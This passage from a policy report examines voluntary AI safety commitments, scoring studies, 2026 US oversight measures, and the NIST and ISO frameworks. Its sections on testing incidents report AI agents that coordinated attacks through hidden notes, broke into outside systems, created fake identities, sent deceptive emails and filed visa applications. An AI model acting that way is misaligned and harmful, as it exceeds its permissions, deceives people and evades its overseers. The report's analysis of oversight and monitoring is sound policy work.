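A company could score zero even if it was building such a programme, as OpenAI may have been. Beside OpenAI's zero, the researchers cite a 2024 news article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", but under the study's rules a news article couldn't earn the point.

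The 16 companies averaged only 17% on this commitment, with Palantir counted as zero. In the detailed tables, Palantir instead gets full marks by default because it doesn't develop frontier models. That raises the average to 23%. Ten other companies scored zero either way.

Companies have a decent excuse for saying little about security, since a detailed description could help a thief. But at least one frontier developer met each of the three tests, so a company can evidently reveal that much without going into such detail.

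### How the 16 companies scored

Across all eight commitments, the companies averaged 54%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Membership helped companies earn two of the 30 points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Those two points explain at most about 7 percentage points of the 33-point gap. Money alone doesn't explain the rest, since Apple and Nvidia are wealthy but ranked below all six members. A more likely reason is that the White House wrote much of the commitments' text for frontier models, and the members include the leading developers of those models.

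Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher than those that signed that September, at 69% compared with 45%. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the difference, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They suspect that the commitments fitted the early signatories' existing business better. All the early signatories except Inflection also belong to the forum. Inflection scored 37%, which is weak evidence that signing early made little difference by itself.

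The average varied greatly by subject:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The 92% is misleading because companies that make no image or audio models received all four points by default. The eight companies that make them averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Many of the eight follow an industry standard for attaching a record of origin to a file, and six sit on its steering committee. Having a shared standard seems to have helped, although these companies also had a commercial interest in it.

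Default points affect the totals too. A company without image or audio models would start with four of the 30 points. It could earn a fifth by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, as all 16 companies did, and a sixth by describing what its product can do. It would then score 20% with very little work. Apple, which does make such models, earned nothing for marking their output and scored below 20%.

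Companies were much more willing to publish information that helped them sell their products. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but only five reported safety tests for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk in the text. They were also the only two that shared non-public information with the government in a sustained way. No company met the criterion for helping citizens understand AI.

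Some of the points companies earned mean little. "Protecting children" could refer to almost anything, so the researchers gave credit for any serious step in the right direction. Meta received the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter scorer could have denied Meta the point under the same commitment.

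The researchers also rejected some of the credit that companies claimed. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers had already counted those documents under public reporting. Salesforce cited a scheme that pays people who find security flaws, but didn't say that the scheme covered its AI systems.

The study judged each company mainly on one flagship model. For Microsoft, this was Phi-4, a small model it developed itself, although it also sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft lost a point because Phi-4's technical report had no tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Such tests matter less for a small model, so Microsoft's score may understate its effort on the models that need it most.

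### How much the policies commit companies to

A company can keep all its promises by promising very little, so Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI examined the content of the 12 published policies. They scored each policy against 65 criteria, from 0% for ignoring a subject to 100% for exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than statements that the company "may consider" something.

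Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best provision from any of the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Part of the policy | What it should contain | Median score | Score with every best provision |
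|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | Known dangers, a search for unknown ones, and scenarios of how harm could happen | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | The most risk the company will accept, with matching thresholds for danger and safeguards | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | Safeguards chosen in advance, and checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Who decides, who challenges them, who audits, and what the company publishes | 20% | 75% |
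| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

The benchmark is demanding because it comes from industries that developed their methods over decades, often by learning from accidents. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a younger field. The last column is a fairer standard, since at least one company has already committed to each provision it is based on. By that measure, the typical policy has a third of what companies have collectively promised.

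Analysing risks is the weakest area. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. These gaps undermine the later steps of an if-then policy. In the cyberattack example, nobody could tell whether a threshold of two networks out of 20 was cautious or reckless.

The policies also do little to help companies find dangers they haven't already listed. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds of risk. For safeguards against a model escaping human control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

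Governance has the largest gap between what companies typically promise and what the best of them do. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. A government could ask for a risk officer and an internal audit now, because other industries have long had both, but it can't copy a good method for setting risk limits from a company's policy, because none of the 12 has one.

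These scores measure whether a company made a commitment and show little about how good that commitment is. A company can earn credit for setting a threshold even if the threshold is far too high, or for promising an outside audit even if it hires a friendly auditor. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, write the policy that came third.

Rankings can change a lot depending on which evidence is used. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Meta's written policy is more explicit than Google DeepMind's about how harm could occur and about monitoring after release. AI Lab Watch counts more than the written policy, and Google DeepMind does better on that broader evidence.

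### Policies that companies missed or weakened

xAI is the best-documented recent case. Its draft policy contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, even though it had committed to sharing such results. The final policy, published in August, no longer contained the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded the ones in the draft.

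xAI could reply that a draft binds nobody. But the order of events is awkward for it, because the company published weaker rules a month after releasing a model that would have exceeded the stronger ones.

Other companies have weakened their policies less visibly. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification. Some revisions are reasonable, for instance if better evidence shows that a danger is smaller than the company feared. But unless companies list their changes and give reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell reasonable revisions from those made under commercial pressure. Several companies also judge risk relative to their competitors, so when one firm lowers its standards, others can use that to justify lowering theirs.

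The newest ratings suggest the retreat continued into 2026. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) describes a third-party review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. In the same week of July, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, published its latest AI Safety Index, in which seven experts graded nine companies. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole was failing to deal with "existential" threats.

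TIC's en la Web's *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (2026) lists grades from the index, which uses 37 indicators in six areas. DeepSeek and Mistral AI received an F, as did xAI. DeepSeek's grade shows how little a signature on the Chinese industry commitments tells an outsider. The table below sets the grades of five companies, including xAI, beside their results in the earlier studies:

| Company | White House promises with public evidence, Wang and colleagues | Content of its safety policy, Stelling and colleagues | Safety index grade, TIC's en la Web |
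|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

The companies rank in a similar order in each column, although their scores differ widely between columns. A company that quotes its 80% and a critic who quotes its 34% can both be accurate, because the 80% measures evidence that the company kept its promises and the 34% measures how much its policy promises. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

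A company can rank high in the index and still be criticized by its reviewers. Krishan (2026) writes in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that Anthropic led five of the index's six areas, but the reviewers singled it out for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and a strike on a girls' school in Iran.

### What public documents leave open

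OpenAI scored highest of any company in the White House study, but its agents caused the Hugging Face breach in July 2026. The score is compatible with the breach because none of the 30 indicators measures whether a company can contain its own agents, and the study's evidence ended 19 months before the breach. More generally, a company can describe an excellent procedure and then fail to follow it when it is needed.

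A company that stays silent has not necessarily broken a promise, either. Of the eight White House commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero for their security, the same as a company that left them unprotected. Wang and colleagues recognise this, but argue that companies which made such public promises, and which say they favour transparency, can fairly be judged on what they disclose. Low scores for disclosure are reasonable grounds for criticism but would be poor grounds for a fine.

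It is even harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The researchers searched for actions from the start of 2023, so their scores can include precautions that companies took before signing. OpenAI, for example, earned credit for a programme that pays people to report flaws, which it launched in April 2023, three months before it signed. Companies also red-team models because customers dislike products that misbehave. Nobody knows what the 16 companies would have done without the commitments, and there is no comparable group that the White House did not ask to make them.

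An average of 54% therefore doesn't show that voluntary commitments achieved half of what they set out to do. They may have achieved much less, if companies mostly promised what they already planned to do, or more, if companies acted without publishing the evidence. A government deciding whether to rely on such promises has to allow for both possibilities, and should be uneasy that the White House created no way to find out which is true.

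### Three ways to write better commitments

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments make future commitments precise by stating the goal of each one and the evidence that would show a company had met it. For example, a government could replace the phrase "appropriately secure environment" with specific steps: the company would limit access to the weights to a named list of staff, record every use of that access, and have an outside security firm confirm both by a fixed date. The company could publish the firm's conclusion and keep the technical details private. The researchers suggest putting this sort of detail in an appendix to keep the main text readable.

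They also want commitments to fit the companies that make them. The White House asked essentially the same things of all 16 companies, so Palantir promised to protect frontier models it didn't develop. A bank that rents a model from OpenAI can't protect weights it doesn't hold, but it can promise to monitor its chatbot's answers to customers. The White House's 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse were a better fit, giving Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

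Finally, the public should be able to verify what companies did. Wang and colleagues suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing that lists the actions it took on each commitment. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its promises to its actions. This format is helpful, although the company itself decides what counts as success. Governments could improve on it by asking companies to record their existing precautions when they sign, so that readers could see six months later which ones were new.

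## Negotiating a voluntary agreement: the United States in 2026

In 2023 the White House collected promises from AI companies but set up no way to check whether they were kept. It sought another voluntary agreement in 2026, when it had more to worry about. Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and by early August three American developers had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. President Trump opposed a federal AI law, and Congress couldn't agree on one. His administration therefore relied on negotiation, apart from one sudden use of legal force in June.

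| Date in 2026 | Step | Terms | Who it covered | Timing | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on early access to models | Public, except for the tests | Developers that volunteer | Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme | None for compulsion |
| 12 June | Export controls | Secret until Bloomberg published the letter | Anthropic | Immediate | Export law, on a doubtful reading |
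| 4 August | Testing framework | Secret | Developers of the most capable closed models, by press accounts | Up to 30 days of review before release | None of its own |
| 29 September | Accord | Public | Six companies | No dates | None of its own |
| 3 December | Deadlines for the accord | Public | The same six | 31 December and 31 January | None of its own |

### An offer of early access

The order Trump signed in June was milder than a May draft he had turned down. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, compares the two. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before its developer shared it with other partners, while the final order allows up to 30. Some industry officials wanted 14. Trump cancelled the signing of the draft, telling reporters that the United States was leading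 China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026).

The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, leads classified tests of how well models can hack. If a model crosses a threshold, the agency's director designates it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government early access and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", which get the model before everyone else.

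Early access makes sense because a model that finds software flaws can help a hospital fix them before criminals use the same model to break into its network. Trump's order lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better defensive tools.

Developers can decline to take part, and one clause rules out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence. Keeping the scheme voluntary allowed Trump to act without Congress and keep the industry on his side. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the risks: major developers might stay out, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The criteria concern only hacking, so they would miss a model that was bad at hacking but could help somebody make a pathogen. In *Trump Drew the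 Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), Olaizola Rosenblat argues that the order created the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

### Export controls against Anthropic

The Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic in a secret letter ten days after the order. The controls barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for the general public. Anthropic kept both models offline for everyone until 1 July.

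The department's legal argument was weak, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who types a question into Fable sees the answer but not the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

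Officials could reply that a competitor might ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation that Anthropic itself has often warned about. But in a similar case, the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code. The department also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet it applied the ban to foreigners from every country. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

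The government may still have been right to worry about the models. Adam Conner, one of the administration's sharpest critics, accepts in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials had no law written for stopping a dangerous model, so they used one written for other purposes. It was quick to apply but hard to defend and far too broad in its effects. A dedicated statute could have given them a temporary power with published conditions and a right of appeal.

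OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 model two weeks later, on 26 June, but limited it to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said he was working with officials towards a general release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the general release. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by then some people in the industry longed for Biden-style regulation.

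### Break-ins during safety tests

The June order addressed the danger that people would use models to hack. In that summer's incidents, the models themselves hacked outsiders while developers and their contractors were testing them.

OpenAI's researchers traced the breach of Hugging Face back weeks, to early May, when agents in a test of an unreleased model struggled with their security tasks and began to leave notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes eventually became a kind of message board where agents shared partly working attacks and divided up the work. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, relays this account from a security conference in Las Vegas. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the breach.

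Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet because Irregular, an outside testing firm, had set up a test incorrectly. The model found a flaw in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes. Irregular stressed that the model hadn't escaped from a sealed environment, and compared the mistake to one that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

Government testers can also lose control of a test. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some safeguards, so these numbers don't measure how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

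These incidents exposed a gap in the June order. The government's 30 days for review come shortly before a developer releases a model to partners. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were already at work on an unreleased model, so a review at the end of development would have come too late.

### A testing framework that the public can't read

At a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August, the White House settled the testing framework that Trump had ordered in June. It decided not to publish the text, but Nolan pieced together some of the terms from press reports and a person familiar with the briefing.

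The framework apparently covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. Nolan's source said nobody had clearly defined either condition. A developer can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, during which the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail and the developer's employees can make only limited use of it. The limit on employee use would improve on the June order because it covers the use of an unreleased model inside a company, though only while the government has the model.

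It is reasonable for the NSA to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, foreign agencies would learn what it looks for and developers could train their models to pass. But this is a poor reason to hide which models the framework covers, who decides, or how a developer can object. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that a rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what's in it.

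Smaller companies' complaints were more commercial. Only a handful of firms attended the discussion of the framework, according to Nolan's source. Companies that publish their models' weights for anyone to download didn't know whether they could submit a model. They feared that customers would treat the government's review as an endorsement and buy closed models from the large developers. Others pointed out that exemption might help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. A small developer could experience both effects, saving money on compliance but losing a bank or hospital that wanted a "government-approved" model.

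The exemption also means that the arrangement doesn't cover the open Chinese models that most worry the US government, from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Those companies were unlikely to join a voluntary American arrangement anyway.

The secrecy drew objections from people who disagree about regulation. Adam Thierer, who advocates "permissionless innovation", predicted something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants oversight placed in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

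### Whether this is licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. He argued in his earlier piece for the Center for American Progress that no single step creates a licence, but that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, a company would hesitate to refuse a request. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the industry, makes the same case in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch.

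The sequence of events supports them, although OpenAI might have cooperated without any threat. OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let NIST examine their major new models before release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Limiting a launch at officials' request goes much further. But most of Conner's evidence comes from June and July, before the framework existed, so it can't show what happens to a company that declines to take part now. His argument would be much weaker if a large developer released a covered model without submitting it and the government did nothing. Because the text is secret, outsiders might not know that the model was covered.

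An unofficial licence can be worse for companies than a real one, as Londoño's comparison with the FDA suggested. Conner also warns of favouritism. In his example, the White House secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. He has no evidence that anyone has planned this, but no public rule would prevent it.

The secrecy also affects other governments. One of Conner's open questions is whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A country that hopes to test American models before release can't plan properly until it knows the answer.

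### The accord of 29 September

The White House published its next agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, on the day the companies signed it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name the people who signed alongside Trump:

- Dario Amodei for Anthropic
- Sundar Pichai for Google
- Mark Zuckerberg for Meta
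- Greg Brockman for OpenAI
- Jensen Huang for Nvidia
- Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

Microsoft, which had joined the August talks, isn't among them. It is easier to get a small group to agree, and this one includes most of the leading American developers. But the accord does nothing about companies outside the group, including the smaller ones that complained in August.

The accord has four layers, all of them inside the company or paid for by it:

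1. Internal controls. The company adopts "robust internal controls" to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models. Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends.
2. Internal monitoring. A team with enough authority checks that the controls work and that models don't hack or enter systems they shouldn't.
3. Independent audits. An "independent external auditor" assesses whether the controls are working.
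4. Board oversight. A committee of the company's directors evaluates the reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

These layers suit the summer's incidents much better than the June order does. In OpenAI's case, a suitable control would have blocked traffic from the test environment to the internet. An internal team might have noticed the agents' notes in May. An auditor could have tried to escape the environment before the agents did, and a board committee could have asked why nobody had acted on the staff's concerns. The weakness is that the committee could read a bad report and do nothing, because the accord contains no penalties and the reports go to the company's own directors.

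Trump's argument for relying on the companies was partly practical. He told reporters that models are very complex and hard for an outsider to "get into". Scribner and colleagues reported that he also expected firms to police each other because "their companies are at stake". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misused AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that lawmakers had not found a consensus. On this view, a voluntary accord was the only agreement available that autumn.

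The signatories varied in their enthusiasm. Huang saw no conflict between innovation and safety, since companies were also building technology to make AI safer. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Amodei said that the risks were "very real" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejected the whole approach. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

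Trump is right that the companies have something to lose, but much of the pressure on them comes from the courts. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such claims provide some legal fallback, which the accord lacks. His idea that companies will police each other is less convincing, because Google, for example, can't inspect OpenAI's test environment, and none of the four layers would let it.

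Since the accord is only "morally binding", in Trump's phrase, embarrassment is the main penalty for breaking it. Embarrassment can deter companies that depend on public trust, but only if the public finds out about the breach.

### A task force and its deadlines

Because the accord originally had no timetable, it was easy to sign and almost impossible to break. For example, a company that had no auditor a year after signing could have said that it was still looking for one.

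Trump announced a task force on 4 October to pursue the work. He named it the Super Intelligence Force, after his administration's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is one of his deputies on the task force. Ferguson's presence could matter because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, for example by lying about an audit.

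The task force's first action followed another testing incident. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test. By mid-October the task force had adopted a charter and told companies to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the accord gave it no penalty to impose.

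On 3 December, task force leaders met the six companies and agreed the first dates. Ashley Gold of the news site Semafor reported them that day, and the White House published them in the evening. Stan lists what each company agreed to do:

| By | Each company is to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
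| 31 January 2027 | Apply minimum standards of its own to those controls, and try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord |

Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). That seems fair, because people can now see if a company misses a deadline. But the wording gets softer towards the end of the list. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet.

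The order of the deadlines also causes problems. A company can hire its auditor a month before it has any standards, so the auditor may start work with nothing definite to audit against. The auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be checking its own advice. The board committee could meet on the day the standards take effect, before there is any record of whether people follow them. Because the standards are internal, the six companies may set six different minimums. There is also no date for finishing an audit, so all six could meet every deadline without producing any audit results.

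### Signs to look for in 2027

In January, the easiest thing to check is whether all six companies name their auditors, but the auditors' terms matter more: what they can examine, whether they can test a live environment, and who can dismiss them. xAI deserves particular attention because it released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised.

In February, outsiders can look for the minimum standards. A good standard would let an outsider recognise a breach, for example by requiring a named manager to approve any internet connection for an agent under test. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" would repeat the problem with the 2023 commitments. A company that publishes nothing may still have good standards, but outsiders cannot hold it to them.

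Later in the year, the most useful evidence would be an audit that criticised the company that commissioned it. Six favourable reports would prove little, especially if models kept breaking into other people's systems. It would be more encouraging if a company published an auditor's criticism with a date for fixing the problem, and better still if a board committee delayed a release because of such criticism. Delays cost money, so companies are unlikely to accept them just to look responsible.

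The number of reported incidents is a poor measure by itself, since it could rise because companies had become more honest or because they were running more agents. Who reveals an incident, and how quickly, is more informative. The monitoring is probably working if companies usually report their own failures within days, but probably not if the news keeps coming from victims and journalists.

The White House's behaviour will matter as much as the companies'. The task force's 120 days end around the middle of February, about two weeks after the last deadline. If a company has missed a deadline by then and the administration names it publicly, the term "morally binding" will have some practical meaning. If officials say nothing, the other five companies will learn that they can miss the next deadline without consequence.

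## Choosing an existing framework to build on

Few governments could get the heads of six frontier developers to a signing ceremony, as the White House did in September 2026. A country with less leverage can start from an existing text. Some cover how an organisation manages the risks of the AI it builds or uses, including who is responsible, what records to keep and when to review them. Others cover what a developer must test a powerful model for before release.

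A country that adopts only a management framework has no rule about dangerous models. Every bank and hospital could follow the framework fully while using a model that nobody had tested for its ability to help make a pathogen. The NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's frameworks deal mainly with management. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice deals with testing models, and China's documents contain some of both.

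### The NIST framework

In a 2020 law, the US Congress ordered NIST to write the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to the framework, NIST issued a formal request for information, held three workshops, and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

The framework splits its four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) into 72 outcomes, which are listed in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023). One is that the organisation has documented the limits of its system's knowledge. Another is that somebody has the means and the responsibility to switch the system off. Most organisations would begin with govern, then map, measure and manage, repeating the cycle as the system or its users change. They can choose only the outcomes that suit them, because NIST doesn't intend the list as a checklist.

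The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the framework as non-binding in May 2026. The framework's largest gap is that it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

### A welfare chatbot in four documents

An invented example shows what the four functions produce. A welfare ministry wants a chatbot that tells people which benefits they can claim and how to apply. It rents a general-purpose model from a frontier developer and connects it to the ministry's guidance. The chatbot only gives advice, and officials still decide claims. A fifth of the questions will be in a minority language.

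Under the govern function, the ministry writes a short policy before it builds anything. The policy makes the head of benefits responsible for the chatbot and adds it to a register of the ministry's AI systems. It also allows no more than 3% of answers to be wrong in a way that could affect a claim. A further page sets out what staff will do if the developer's service fails and how the ministry would retire the chatbot.

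Under map, officials describe who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong. The chatbot might tell an ineligible man that he qualifies and waste his time on an application, or tell an eligible widow that she doesn't qualify. The second error is worse because she may never apply, which leaves no rejected claim for anyone to review. Officials enter both errors in a risk register and estimate how likely and how harmful each is. They then make a first decision about whether to go ahead.

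Under measure, benefits officers write 1,000 test questions with correct answers. The chatbot gets 12 of the 800 questions in the majority language wrong (1.5%) and 16 of the 200 in the minority language (8%). Its overall error rate is 2.8%, just within the ministry's limit.

One of NIST's outcomes is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, so the 8% error rate should appear in the file. But the framework doesn't specify whether the 3% limit applies to all answers together or to each language separately. The choice greatly affects claimants. If people ask 50,000 questions a year, a fifth of them in the minority language, the chatbot would give about 600 wrong answers in the majority language and 800 in the minority one.

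Under manage, the head of benefits decides to launch the chatbot in the majority language only and send questions in other languages to staff. In her decision memo, she accepts the remaining 600 or so wrong answers a year and explains why a phone line alone would serve people worse. She also names the person who can switch the chatbot off, and sets out how claimants can complain and how the ministry will contact anyone it has given wrong advice.

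| Function | What the ministry has on paper | Typical entry |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | An AI policy and a register of systems | The head of benefits is responsible; at most 3% of answers may be wrong |
| Map | A description of the chatbot's use and a risk register | Eligible person told she doesn't qualify: fairly likely, serious, hard to detect |
| Measure | A test plan and a results report | 1.5% wrong in the majority language, 8% in the minority language |
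| Manage | A signed decision, a monitoring plan and an incident log | Launch in one language; staff answer the rest |

If the widow later complains, an auditor can use the file to find out who accepted the risk and on what evidence. But the file could have been just as complete if the ministry had set its limit at 10% and launched in both languages.

The file also contains very little about the rented model. The ministry can record the developer as a supplier and ask for its safety test results, but it can't test for itself whether the model could help somebody attack a power station. None of the 72 outcomes specifies that test or a result that should stop a release.

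### NIST's revisions and additions

NIST partly covered these dangers in a supplement on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The supplement, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists 12 risks. They include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and "confabulation", meaning confident but false answers, which is the welfare chatbot's main problem.

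NIST deliberately left speculative risks from more advanced systems out of the supplement. On biological weapons, it cited research in which models gave little more help than a search engine. But Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. A country that adopted the supplement in 2024 and never reviewed it would be relying on a reassuring finding about obsolete models.

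NIST is also revising the main framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI (for "super intelligence") Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. NIST's diagram of the draft keeps the same four functions, so a ministry that has organised its files around them probably won't have to start again. Version 1.0 remains the finished text until NIST completes the new one.

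Two other NIST projects may interest a country that wants more detail. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for a version of its risk management framework for operators of critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). In November it sought comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. That draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is much closer to a text on testing models, but it is a separate document, so a law that adopts only the risk management framework would leave it out.

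### ISO/IEC 42001

The ministry in the example checked its own work. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation can have an outsider check its work and potentially award a certificate. A joint ISO and IEC committee on AI wrote the standard with experts from national standards bodies, which voted on the final text. Readers have to pay for the standard, whereas NIST's framework is free.

The standard describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls some part of its work. It has the same basic structure as ISO's well-known standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can reuse a lot of its paperwork. To earn a certificate, an organisation would normally:

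1. Choose the scope, which could be the whole organisation or one department.
2. Adopt an AI policy and give named people responsibility for it.
3. Assess the risks of its AI systems, including their effects on individuals and society.
4. Go through a list of 38 controls, such as keeping records of training data, and justify leaving any out.
5. Run the system, audit it internally and have senior managers review the results.
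6. Pay a certifier to examine the documents, interview staff and check a sample of records.

A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. In 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers that covers matters such as their competence. A government that wants to rely on certificates should require certifiers to meet this standard.

In the welfare ministry, a certifier would look for the 3% limit, the test report and the signed decision, and would check whether staff had followed their own procedure. The certifier wouldn't normally test the chatbot with questions about disability benefit. The standard also doesn't set an acceptable error rate or list dangerous abilities that a frontier developer has to test for.

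ISO/IEC 42001 works best in purchasing, because a ministry with 50 potential suppliers can't inspect how each one manages AI. If the ministry requires a certificate, the suppliers pay for that inspection instead, which is convenient for the ministry but can shut out small local firms.

### Singapore's model frameworks

Singapore has written several shorter guides for different kinds of AI. Its data protection commission and Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, produced the first in 2019 and revised it in 2020. The first guide covers who is responsible for AI within an organisation, how much humans should be involved in decisions, how to run AI systems, and how to communicate with the people they affect.

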